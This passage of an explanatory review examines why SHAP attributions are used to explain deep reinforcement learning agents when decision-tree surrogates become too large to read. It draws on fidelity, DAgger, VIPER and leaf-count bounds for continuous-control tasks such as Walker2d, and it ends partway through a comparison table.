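# SHAP explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents, and why they are used where decision trees fail

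## What a trained agent computes and what it means to explain it afterwards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent receives numbers that describe its situation and outputs an action. The environment then changes and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network turns the numbers describing the situation into actions. The trained network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights that mean nothing to a person reading them.

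People who want a deep reinforcement learning agent to control traffic lights, a car or a power grid have good reason to ask what its actions depend on. They can train a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, to copy the agent, and then read the tree. They can also compute SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) values for the agent itself. These values divide each action among the agent's numerical inputs. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, 2024) says that many researchers resort to SHAP for complex agents because readable trees for these agents are hard or impossible to find.

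### A robot that walks

Walker2d is a standard test task in Gymnasium, a library of reinforcement learning environments. A flat robot has to walk to the right. It has a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, joined by six hinges. It moves in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways.

The observation is what the agent receives at each step, here a list of 17 numbers called features. Eight are positions: the height and angle of the torso and the angles of the six joints. The other nine are velocities: the torso's forward speed, vertical speed and rate of rotation, and the rates at which the six joints turn. OpenAI's *Part 1*, which opens an introductory course on reinforcement learning, distinguishes the observation from the state, a complete description of the world. Many authors use the two words loosely, and for the walker they differ little. By default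 the observation leaves out how far the robot has already walked, so the agent's actions cannot depend directly on that distance, and an explanation in terms of features cannot attribute any part of an action to it.

An action is a list of six numbers between −1 and 1. Each number is called an action dimension and sets the torque on one hinge. A step lasts 0.008 seconds of simulated time, so the agent sets all six torques 125 times per simulated second.

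The function that maps the observation to the action is the policy. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic one draws the action at random from a distribution that depends on the observation. OpenAI's chapter gives an example of a policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. A network of that shape for the walker, with 17 inputs and 6 outputs, would have 5,702 adjustable numbers. That is tiny by current standards, but a person still couldn't work out the policy by reading the numbers, because every feature feeds into all 64 units of the first layer and through them into every torque. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's book *Interpretable Machine Learning*, makes the general point that a single output can involve millions of multiplications and that no human can follow the exact route from input to output.

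Reward comes at every step. For the walker it is

reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques),

where the 1 is a bonus for still being upright and the last term is a small charge for effort. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. An episode of Walker2d lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds. It ends sooner if the height of the torso leaves the range from 0.8 to 2 metres or the torso tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees) either way.

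The walker that Engelhardt and colleagues trained reached an average return of about 4,470. If it stayed up for all 1,000 steps, it received 1,000 points for that and lost at most 6 points to the effort penalty. The remaining 3,470 or so must then have come from speed, which works out at 28 metres per episode at roughly 3.5 metres per second, closer to a run than a walk.

Versions 2 to 4 of this robot had different friction on each foot, 1.9 on the left and 0.9 on the right, according to the notes on the current version in Gymnasium's *Walker2D*. Engelhardt and colleagues used version 4. If one leg's features count for more than the other's in an explanation of their agent, the difference may come from the robot's body rather than from a quirk of what the agent learned.

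### Choosing from a list and setting a dial

The walker's actions are continuous, so a torque can take any value in its range. In other tasks the actions are discrete, and the agent picks one option from a fixed list. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* comes in both forms, with the same spacecraft, eight features and rewards. In the discrete form, the agent can do nothing or fire the left, main or right engine. In the continuous form, it outputs two numbers between −1 and 1. One sets the throttle of the main engine, which is off below zero and rises from half to full power between 0 and 1. The other controls the side engines, which are off between −0.5 and 0.5 and fire harder as the number approaches −1 or 1.

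For the discrete lander, explaining an action means answering a simple question, such as why the agent fired the main engine rather than taking one of the other three actions. The continuous lander has two action dimensions, so each step raises two questions about amounts, such as why the throttle was 0.7 rather than 0.6 or 0.8. The walker has six action dimensions, and the six questions are hard to answer separately because a torque on the left knee only makes sense alongside what the hip and the other leg are doing at the same moment.

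### Explanations made after training

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreed way of classifying them, but two distinctions recur. The first is between intrinsic and post-hoc explanations. An intrinsic explanation comes with the policy, because the policy already has a readable form such as a short set of rules, while a post-hoc explanation is produced after training, without changing the policy. The second is between local and global explanations. A local explanation accounts for one action in one state, such as the torque applied to the left thigh at a given instant, while a global explanation describes the whole policy.

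A surrogate is a simpler model that a researcher trains to imitate the agent and then interprets instead. It can be a decision tree, a formula, a graph or a short program. Saulières lists 34 works that build surrogates of a policy, and 17 of them use decision trees. A surrogate is a global explanation because it covers every state the agent might meet, but it also provides local explanations of single actions. In a decision tree, the tests along the path from the root to an action explain why the tree outputs that action, though not necessarily why the agent chose it.

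The weak point of any surrogate is that the reader learns why the surrogate acts as it does, which explains the agent only if the two act alike. Fidelity measures how closely they do. With discrete actions, it can be the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the agent choose the same action. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) measures it this way for agents that play Atari video games. With continuous actions, an exact match is too much to expect, so the natural measure is the average distance between the surrogate's actions and the agent's.

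A copy with high fidelity can still perform badly. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a surrogate built by logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model, had 82.9% fidelity to an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man but played badly. A decision tree for another game, Road Runner, had only 54.7% fidelity and played very well. This is probably because fidelity counts all steps equally, even though some mistakes are harmless and others end the game. A copy of the walker's policy that went badly wrong on one step in a hundred would do so more than once per simulated second.

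Some authors use the word fidelity differently. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to explanations of any kind and describes a test in which researchers remove the features that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. A bigger drop means higher fidelity. This is a sensible test of an explanation, but it doesn't require a second model to match the agent's actions, so it is better to keep this meaning separate from the fidelity of a surrogate.

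Feature attribution works on the agent's own network, so it needs no copy. It assigns each feature a share of one of the network's outputs. Suppose the walker's average torque on the left thigh is 0.1 and in some state the agent sets it to 0.6. SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 among the 17 features. It might assign 0.3 to the torso's angle, 0.25 to its forward speed and −0.05 to the other 15 features combined. Each feature's share is its SHAP value, and the shares add up to the difference. The explanation is local because it applies only to this torque in this state. For a global explanation, researchers average the size of each feature's shares over many states.

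Attribution therefore avoids the problem of a copy that acts differently from the agent, since it works on the agent's actual outputs. But Molnar's chapter notes that the attributions are themselves a kind of model on top of the one they explain, and so may not suit high-stakes justification. Seventeen numbers that sum to 0.5 also explain less than a tree does. They attribute 0.3 of the torque to the torso's angle, but don't show what the agent would have done if the torso had leaned the other way.

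The meaning of "post-hoc" also varies between papers. Engelhardt and colleagues contrast decision trees with "post-hoc explanations", meaning SHAP and related methods. Under Saulières's definition, a surrogate tree trained to copy a finished agent is post-hoc as well, and a tree is intrinsic only if it is itself the agent's policy. Engelhardt and colleagues' argument depends on the difference between two ways of explaining an agent after training, reading a surrogate and attributing the agent's own actions to features.

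### Six control tasks

Engelhardt and colleagues studied SHAP on six Gymnasium tasks, all with continuous observations and at least two continuous action dimensions. Walker2d is one of the larger tasks. They trained one agent per task with existing software and published settings, using either TD3 or TQC, two algorithms for continuous control. They aimed for agents that perform well and consistently.

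| Task | Features | Action dimensions | Average return over 100 episodes | What ends an episode early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 2 | 279 ± 29 | Crashing, leaving the screen, coming to rest |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 354 ± 2 | Nothing |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 3,660 ± 6 | Falling or tilting |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 4,470 ± 13 | Falling or tilting |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 12,098 ± 107 | Nothing |
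| Ant | 27 | 8 | 5,967 ± 810 | Torso too low or too high |

The returns are not comparable between rows, because each task has its own reward formula. The figure after each ± shows how much the return varied between episodes.

The lander must come down gently on a pad and loses 100 points if it crashes. The other five tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and all reward fast movement in one direction. They differ in the body the agent controls and, above all, in what happens when that body loses its balance.

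Gymnasium's *Swimmer* is a chain of three links in a two-dimensional pool that pushes itself along by turning the two joints between them. It cannot fall, so every episode runs the full 1,000 steps. Gymnasium's *Hopper* is a torso on a single leg, with three joints, that has to move by hopping. Its episode ends early if the torso drops below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. The walker's tilt limit is five times as large, and the walker has a second leg to catch itself with.

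The two-legged runner in Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* has as many features and torques as the walker. It can tumble because nothing limits the angle of its body, but a tumble does not end the episode and lowers the reward only through the distance the robot fails to cover. Gymnasium's *Ant* has four legs with two joints each and moves in three dimensions. Its episode ends when the height of the torso leaves the range from 0.2 to 1 metre. This limit applies regardless of which way up the ant is, and Engelhardt and colleagues observed ants that fell on their backs. The ant has 27 features in version 4 of the task, which they used. The current version adds 78 measurements of contact forces by default, for a total of 105.

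Engelhardt and colleagues tested how these agents' SHAP values change with the sample of observations that stands in for missing features. They also compared which features SHAP ranks highest with how much return the agent loses when it runs without each feature. For Swimmer, they also tracked the SHAP values at each time step.

### The argument for turning to SHAP

Engelhardt and colleagues explain why they use SHAP in two paragraphs of their review of earlier work, where they distinguish simple agents from complex ones by example. A simple agent has, for example, fewer than ten inputs and one action dimension. Their examples of complex agents are those for the MuJoCo tasks, which have 8 to 27 features and several continuous action dimensions. Swimmer has only eight features, so its agent counts as complex only because it has to set two torques.

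1. Decision trees can imitate simple but non-trivial agents, and where they succeed they explain the agent through rules that people can understand.
2. For more complex agents it can be difficult or impossible to find a small tree that works, and a large tree is no longer readable.
3. Researchers can compute SHAP values for many features and aggregate them across several action dimensions.
4. Therefore, in the cases where trees fail, many works resort to explanations based on SHAP.

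## How a decision tree is copied from a trained agent, and when the copy can be read

The methods that have produced successful decision trees all use the trained agent as a teacher. The agent supplies the correct action for any state, and an ordinary tree-fitting algorithm fits a tree to these pairs of states and actions.

### Fitting a tree to recordings

To copy an agent trained on the discrete Lunar Lander, a researcher runs it for some episodes and stores the eight features and the chosen action at every step. This gives a table with thousands of rows, and the task is to predict the action from the features. The usual tool is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), an algorithm that Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984.

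CART starts with all the rows in one group. It tries every feature and every threshold and keeps the split that leaves the two groups least mixed. A common measure of mixing is the Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of each action's squared share of the rows. Suppose the agent fired the main engine in 60 of 100 rows and did nothing in the other 40. The impurity is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. A split on vertical speed might produce one group of 50 with 48 main-engine rows and another group of 50 with 12. This split is good because it lowers the average impurity to about 0.22.

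CART then splits each group in the same way until it reaches a limit on depth or on the number of leaves. Each leaf outputs the most common action among its rows. The tree is axis-aligned because every split compares one feature with one threshold. If the action is a continuous number, CART chooses splits that reduce the spread of the actions instead, and each leaf outputs the average action among its rows.

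### Letting the tree act

A tree fitted this way can match the recordings well and still fail when it controls the lander. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, trace such failures to two properties of the recordings. An agent that balances a pole well spends nearly all its time close to upright, so rows from there far outnumber those that matter for getting there. A good agent also avoids bad states, so the recordings contain no examples of how to get out of them. Because the tree is less accurate than the agent, it soon drifts into such a state, where its output is little more than a guess and can take it further off course.

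Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quantify how the copy's mistakes compound. Let ε be the probability that the copy errs in a state the agent visits, and T the number of steps in an episode. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the copy would make εT mistakes per episode on average. In the worst case it makes εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the average rises from one mistake per episode to 1,000, or one at every step.

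Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects data where the copy actually goes:

1. Run the agent, record states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Let the tree control the environment and record the states it reaches.
3. Compute the action the agent would have taken in each of these states.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones and fit a new tree to all of them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times and keep the best tree.

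The third step requires access to the agent itself, since old recordings cannot supply its action in a state it never visited.

DAgger improves the guarantee to roughly uTε, where ε is now the error on states that the copies reach and u is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the agent takes over immediately afterwards. If the agent can recover from a mistake, u is small and the total reward lost grows only in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T when a mistake ends the episode, as a fall does for Hopper, and the improvement then disappears. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) points out that the proof also assumes a type of learning algorithm that does not exist for decision trees.

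The case for using DAgger with trees is mainly experimental. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made about 40,000 copies of trained agents, using trees, linear formulas and small networks. On classic control problems and MuJoCo robots, DAgger produced better copies than training only on recordings of the agent.

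### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger, like fidelity, gives all mistakes equal weight. High above the pad, the lander can fire almost any engine for one step without consequence, but just before touchdown the wrong engine can cause a crash. A small tree has few leaves and should use them for states where the choice of engine matters.

Bastani and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called VIPER, which uses two quantities that many agents learn during training. V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the agent chooses every action. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the first action is a and the agent chooses all later ones. VIPER gives each state the weight

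V(s) − lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a,

which is what the worst possible action would cost. Suppose that high up V is 200 and the worst action lowers it to 198, while near the ground V is 100 and the worst action lowers it to −100. The weights are 2 and 200. VIPER then draws a new training set from the collected states in proportion to their weights, so the state near the ground is a hundred times as likely to appear in it, and fits a tree with CART. The rest of the procedure is DAgger.

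VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) to win every point in the Atari game Pong, using features extracted from the screen, while plain DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459. On cart-pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, a tree with one question and two leaves was enough for a perfect score.

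Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer can check. In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 test games, but a program for checking logical formulas found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The researchers located the faulty region, added one question at the top of the tree, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. A neural network would be hard to repair this way. But a tree that a computer can check in seconds may still be far too large for a person to read. The tree for Atari Pong has 769 nodes, 385 of which are leaves.

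VIPER does not always outperform DAgger. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison on the original Pong and found that both methods gave equally good trees for a given number of nodes. They suggest that their results may differ because their agents' Q-values were poor, or because their trees could compare two features in one question and had a limit on leaves rather than depth.

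The weighting suits discrete actions. If an agent has four options, the worst is the one with the lowest value, and the tree either matches the agent's choice or doesn't. But if the action is a torque between −1 and 1, the worst action is often an extreme that no reasonable copy would output, so the reward lost by taking it is a poor guide to the reward lost by being off by 0.1. The 2024 method of Kohler and colleagues therefore uses the weights only for discrete actions and plain DAgger for continuous ones.

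Even with good weights, a small tree can waste leaves by imitating an agent too complicated for it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) shows this on Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. On a 12-by-12 grid, VIPER's tree of depth 3 used leaves to copy the agent's behaviour in an area the tree never reached. It scored 0.19 on a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for the best possible policy. The best tree of the same size that a solver found in two hours scored 0.68.

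CART adds its own weakness because it picks splits one at a time and never revises them. In another of Vos and Verwer's tasks, the right action depends on two coordinates jointly, and a split on either one alone barely separates the actions. VIPER scored 0.34 on this task and the solver scored 1. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) speeds up this kind of search considerably. The search still needs a complete description of the environment, and the trees it finds are new policies rather than explanations of an agent that has already been trained.

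### What makes a tree readable

A person can read a tree if they can follow it by hand from the features of one state, such as the walker's state at a single moment, to the action.

Researchers call this property simulatability. Kohler and colleagues (2025) divide it into how hard it is to work out a single action and how hard it is to read the whole policy. The two standard measures of tree size, depth and number of leaves, correspond to these in turn. According to *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025), a tree's depth is the largest number of conditions a reader has to check for one decision, and its number of leaves is the number of rules in the whole tree. A tree of depth 3 has at most 8 leaves, one of depth 5 at most 32, and one of depth 10 at most 1,024.

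Papers differ on how small a tree or set of rules must be for people to read it. Vos and Verwer choose depth 3 and acknowledge that the exact limit is debatable. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) allows up to 32 rules of five conditions each, citing research on how people avoid mental effort when making decisions. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites a suggested limit of five to nine conditions per explanation. These limits are conventions with some support from psychology, and none comes from an experiment in which people read policies of different sizes.

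The closest thing to such an experiment is a survey by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*. They gave 69 people 98 questions about trees that sort examples into classes, and for most of the tasks measured how long people took and whether they answered correctly. The depth of the deepest leaf a person had to reach to answer the question mattered most. The number of leaves is therefore only a proxy for how hard a tree is to use. A large tree can be easier to use than a smaller one if most questions about it end at shallower leaves. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves, so the survey gives no direct evidence about trees with a hundred.

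A tree can also be too small to be useful. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) compares two trees for classifying mushrooms. The first uses a single test, on odour. The second uses about six tests on average, and a reader learns much more from it about which features matter and how they combine. Depth and leaf count also don't measure how hard each test is to understand, which matters for oblique trees, where a test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold.

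### Seven tasks with one action dimension

Engelhardt and colleagues reported their best results for small trees in their 2023 paper. Their algorithm, ITER, is similar to DAgger. It starts with 20,000 recorded steps. Each round, it adds 1,000 states from episodes run by the best tree so far and labels them with the agent's actions. Oblique trees vary a lot with their random starting values, so the researchers fitted ten each time and kept the best.

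The seven tasks tested all have a single action dimension. A tree solved a task if its average return reached a set threshold. The table gives the smallest depth at which a tree solved each task, and "10+" means that no tree up to depth 10 solved it.

| Task | Features | Action | Recordings, axis-aligned | ITER, axis-aligned | Recordings, oblique | ITER, oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | 3 options | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
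| CartPole | 4 | 2 options | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| CartPole-SwingUp | 5 | 3 options | 10+ | 10+ | 10+ | 7 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 options | 10+ | 10+ | 10+ | 2 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 3 options | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | Continuous | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pendulum | 3 | Continuous | 10+ | 7 | 9 | 5 |

On the lander, axis-aligned trees failed at every depth, with or without ITER, and so did oblique trees fitted to recordings. An oblique tree fitted with ITER solved it with three questions and four leaves, using 31 adjustable numbers compared with the agent's 9,797. Oblique trees also solved the lander at depth 2 when the researchers trained them on random states from a box around the visited states, but that method failed on Acrobot at every depth.

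A decision tree that solves a task can still be hard to read. The tree for CartPole-SwingUp has depth 7, so it can have up to 127 questions and 128 leaves, for a task with five features and three possible actions. The lander's tree is tiny, but each of its questions uses a weighted sum of eight features, including speeds, angles and leg contacts. Engelhardt and colleagues admit that such sums are difficult to interpret, and they did not test the trees on people. Instead, they varied the weights and observed how the return changed. The lander's vertical speed, tilt and horizontal speed mattered most, and the leg contacts least.

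A second difficulty is that a tree can perform well without copying its agent faithfully. With ITER, oblique trees beat the agent they came from on every task except CartPole-SwingUp. For MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, Engelhardt and colleagues plotted the agent's action for every combination of position and speed. The plot showed odd patches in regions the car never visits, while the tree had a simple boundary. A tree that smooths out the agent's quirks is a better controller but a less accurate guide to what the agent computes. The researchers judged their trees mainly by return, which doesn't measure how often a tree and its agent choose the same action.

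### A power grid with 219 possible actions

A more recent tree is borderline readable. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained an agent to keep a simulated grid of 14 substations running. The agent relieves overloaded lines by changing how equipment is connected, and it chooses among 219 discrete actions. It observes well over a hundred features, including the load on each of 20 lines, generator output, demand and the current connections.

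The researchers recorded only stressed states, in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. This filter has roughly the same effect as VIPER's weights, since a wrong action matters little when no line is heavily loaded. They then fitted an axis-aligned tree with at most 100 leaves. The tree has a depth of 18. It picks the agent's most probable action in 78.3% of test states and one of the agent's top three in 99.9%.

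With 100 leaves and a depth of 18, the tree is too large by any of the limits above, but it is very lopsided. According to Dmitruka and Freivalds, its largest leaf, near the top, covers 89.6% of the samples and always outputs the same action, a reconfiguration of one substation. Most of the smaller leaves output one other action. An operator could learn the main behaviour from a few questions about which equipment is connected where, and would need the deep branches only for rare cases. The lopsidedness also makes the 78% agreement less impressive, because at least 68 of those percentage points come from that one leaf if the test states are distributed like the samples.

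The tree also kept the grid running longer than the agent. It reached the three-week limit in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the agent, whose training had probably not fully converged. To see which features each relied on, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time. The agent relied mainly on the line loads, and the tree mainly on how the equipment was connected. This test can mislead when features are correlated, but an operator who read the tree to learn why the agent switches a substation would probably identify the wrong features.

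Dmitruka and Freivalds think a compact tree succeeded because the agent keeps reusing a few actions, so the tree mostly has to decide when to use them. A policy that sets six torques to slightly different values at every step doesn't reuse a small set of actions in this way.

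## Why many observations and continuous actions make trees too large to read

With one fixed action per leaf, a tree with 100 leaves can output at most 100 different actions. That is enough for an agent that chooses among four options, but the walker's torques vary smoothly with its posture, and a tree can only approximate a smooth change in steps. The problem is worse if a single tree has to predict several torques accurately. Small errors at every step may also add up until the robot falls, so the tree has to be more accurate, and therefore larger.

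### Steps in place of a slope

Suppose an agent observes k features, each between 0 and 1, and its action is their mean. How many leaves does an axis-aligned tree need for its action to always be within 0.1 of the agent's?

Because the tree is axis-aligned, the states that reach a given leaf form a box with one dimension per feature, so two features give a rectangle. The agent's action is lowest in the corner where every feature is smallest and highest in the opposite corner. These two actions differ by the average length of the box's sides. One fixed action can be within 0.1 of both only if they differ by at most 0.2.

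The sides of every box must therefore average 0.2 or less. Among boxes with the same average side, the one with equal sides has the largest volume, so no box has a volume above 0.2^k. The boxes must fill the space of states, which has volume 1, so the tree needs at least 1/0.2^k = 5^k leaves.

With k features, the tree needs 5^k leaves, which is 25 for two features, 390,625 for eight, as in Swimmer and the lunar lander, and about 763 billion for the walker's 17. Better thresholds cannot reduce this number, since cutting each feature into five equal intervals already gives exactly 5^k boxes. Yet a single linear formula, the average of the features, reproduces the agent exactly.

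By the same calculation, a tree with 1,024 leaves has a worst error of at least 0.016 for two features, 0.21 for eight and 0.33 for 17. A single leaf that always outputs 0.5 has a worst error of 0.5, so with 17 features, 1,024 leaves reduce the worst error by at most about 0.17. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) describes the general pattern for trees with fixed leaves, in which the error falls as the tree grows, but exponentially more slowly when there are more features.

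*A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models* (2021) proves a related result about training data for functions that are sums of s smooth terms, each depending on one feature, such as the mean. For a broad class of trees that includes CART, provided the leaf values come from different data than the splits, the expected squared error cannot shrink faster than n^(−2/(s+2)), where n is the number of training examples. Halving this error takes at least four times as many examples when s is 2, and at least 32 times as many when s is 8. Someone copying an agent can query it for as many actions as they like, so the main limit on a tree that a person has to read is usually the number of leaves, not the amount of data.

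The steps also affect how a robot moves. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a decision tree to copy an agent that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart with a continuous force. Their depth-7 tree earned a perfect return, keeping the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes. But the agent held the pole nearly still with small, smooth corrections, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and pushing right, so the pole rocked between two angles. On a real machine, this switching would wear out the motor. The tree also explains the agent poorly, because the agent doesn't switch this way.

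Al-Tamari and Kadour gave even this tree an extra feature, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its rate of rotation. Without it, an axis-aligned tree would need a staircase of splits to represent a boundary that depends on both angle and rate.

Giving a tree more actions to choose from can make it perform worse. Kaptein (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Action Environments*, tested this on Pendulum, where the agent swings a pendulum upright with a single torque. The trees had at most 16 leaves and learned by trial and error rather than by copying an agent. Their average return was −500 with three evenly spaced torques to choose from and −1,029 with 64 (0 is the best possible). A tree with 16 leaves can use at most 16 of the 64 torques, and a larger set is also harder to learn from. When Kaptein instead let each leaf hold any torque, raised the limit to 32 leaves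 and trained for longer, the tree matched a neural network at about −200. So 32 fixed actions can be enough for one torque and three features.

### One tree for all the torques, or one for each

When actions have several dimensions, a researcher can fit a separate tree for each dimension or one joint tree in which every leaf gives a complete action. Kaptein's method in principle fits a joint tree, but Pendulum is not a test of this because its action is a single torque.

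In an example with four features and two actions, the first action is the mean of features 1 and 2, and the second is the mean of features 3 and 4. The permitted error is again 0.1. Separate trees for the two actions need at least 25 leaves each, or 50 in total. In a joint tree, every box must be small enough for both actions. Its first two sides can cover an area of at most 0.04, and so can its last two, so its volume is at most 0.0016 and the tree needs at least 625 leaves.

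If each of six torques is the average of two features that no other torque uses, six separate trees would need only 150 leaves in total, but a joint tree would need about 244 million.

This example is the worst case for a joint tree because the two actions depend on entirely different features. If the second action were half the difference between features 1 and 2, the same 25 squares would work for both actions, and the joint tree would be smaller than two separate ones. A walking robot probably falls between these cases, because its hip and knee torques both depend on the torso's posture but may change at different thresholds.

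One way to build the 625-leaf tree is to attach a copy of the second 25-leaf tree to every leaf of the first. The path to a single action is then no longer than the two separate paths combined, so explaining one step takes the same effort with the large tree as with the two small ones. Reading the whole policy takes far more effort, because the large tree has 625 leaves and the two small ones have 50 in total.

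With separate trees, however, no leaf shows which torques go together. To see what the walker does when it pushes off, a reader has to follow six paths and combine the results. The agent may never output that combination. If the hip's tree changes its torque a few time steps before the knee's tree does, each tree can be close to the agent on average while the leg as a whole moves oddly.

### Small errors over a thousand steps

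Ross and colleagues' bound on compounding mistakes counts a mistake whenever the copy picks a different action from the agent. This works when there are four actions to choose from, but it is useless for continuous torques. Each leaf of the tree outputs a fixed torque, which almost never equals the agent's exactly, so nearly every step counts as a mistake. For continuous actions, we need to measure the size of the error and its effect on the robot's movement.

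Suppose the tree's errors tilt the torso an extra 0.001 radians away from the agent's course at each step. If the robot's motion shrinks any existing deviation by 10% per step, the total never exceeds 0.01 radians, which is too small to notice. If the motion enlarges it by 10% per step, the deviation passes one radian within 50 steps, or 0.4 seconds for the walker. The walker's episode ends at a tilt of one radian.

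*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions, the error of any smooth, deterministic copy that learns only from recordings can grow exponentially with the length of the episode in some tasks, even though disturbances die down by themselves and the agent's policy is smooth. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) draws the same contrast.

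A tree with fixed leaves is not smooth, so this theorem doesn't cover it, but another in the same paper does. It shows that if the system may be unstable, as a pole balanced on a cart is, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. Neither theorem applies to DAgger, which keeps querying the agent. The theorems are a reason to avoid fitting trees to recordings alone, but they don't prove that trees must be large.

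In *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees*, Cichocki (2025) used DAgger to copy agents for three robots with 4, 8 and 11 features. Twelve leaves were enough to match the agent on Inverted Pendulum (a pole on a cart) and Swimmer. On Hopper, trees with fewer than 50 leaves scored less than 1,000, and even trees with 1,000 leaves reached only about 3,000, compared with the agent's 3,766. Hopper has the most features and the most torques of the three, but its episodes also end when the robot falls. Cichocki names both the number of features and the early endings as possible reasons, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

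A tiny difference between trees can cause a fall. In the same experiments, two trees for Inverted Pendulum had nearly the same structure and similarly low average errors on the training data. One kept the pole up for all 10,000 steps, and the other let it fall after an average of 597. Cichocki's explanation is that a tree that balances well never visits the states in which the pole is about to fall, so DAgger adds thousands of harmless states to the data and the next tree gets the few critical ones wrong. A reader comparing the two diagrams would have little chance of spotting the bad tree.

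### Why real trees can be smaller than the bound

Engelhardt and colleagues class Swimmer among the complex agents, yet Cichocki's tree for it has 12 leaves, while the formula gives 390,625 for eight features. The numbers differ partly because Swimmer's policy is not the mean of its features, and partly because the formula sets a stricter standard than a tree has to meet to be useful.

The estimate of billions of leaves assumes that the tree must be accurate in every possible state, including those where all the features are extreme at once. If the 17 features were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, their mean would lie between 0.4 and 0.6 about 85% of the time. A single leaf that always outputs 0.5 would be accurate enough in those states. The billions of leaves are needed only for the remaining 15%, which may or may not include the states that matter for staying upright.

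The features of a running robot are not independent either. A steady gait repeats the same cycle of postures, so the agent stays almost entirely on a thin loop through the 17-dimensional space. In the extreme case where all the features always rise and fall together, the mean equals any one of them, and five leaves are enough for any number of features. Methods for fitting trees take advantage of this. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026), for instance, samples only near the states the agent visits, because covering the whole space scales poorly with the number of features.

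A tree can be far smaller than the bound and still be much too large to read. Bastani and colleagues fitted a tree to an agent for the half-cheetah task. The tree copied the agent well, scoring 4,014 compared with the agent's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, including 4,879 leaves.

### Trees with up to 1,024 leaves

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) is the most useful recent comparison across tasks. Ringer and Tokic copied ten agents into trees with at most 1,024 leaves, then tried to shrink the trees. Six of the tasks have continuous actions.

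| Task | Features | Action dimensions | Tree's return | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 1 | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 1 | −207 ± 212 | −174 ± 107 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 2 | 236 ± 96 | 262 ± 64 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 5,023 ± 356 | 8,898 ± 124 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 1,815 ± 1,061 | 3,917 ± 401 |

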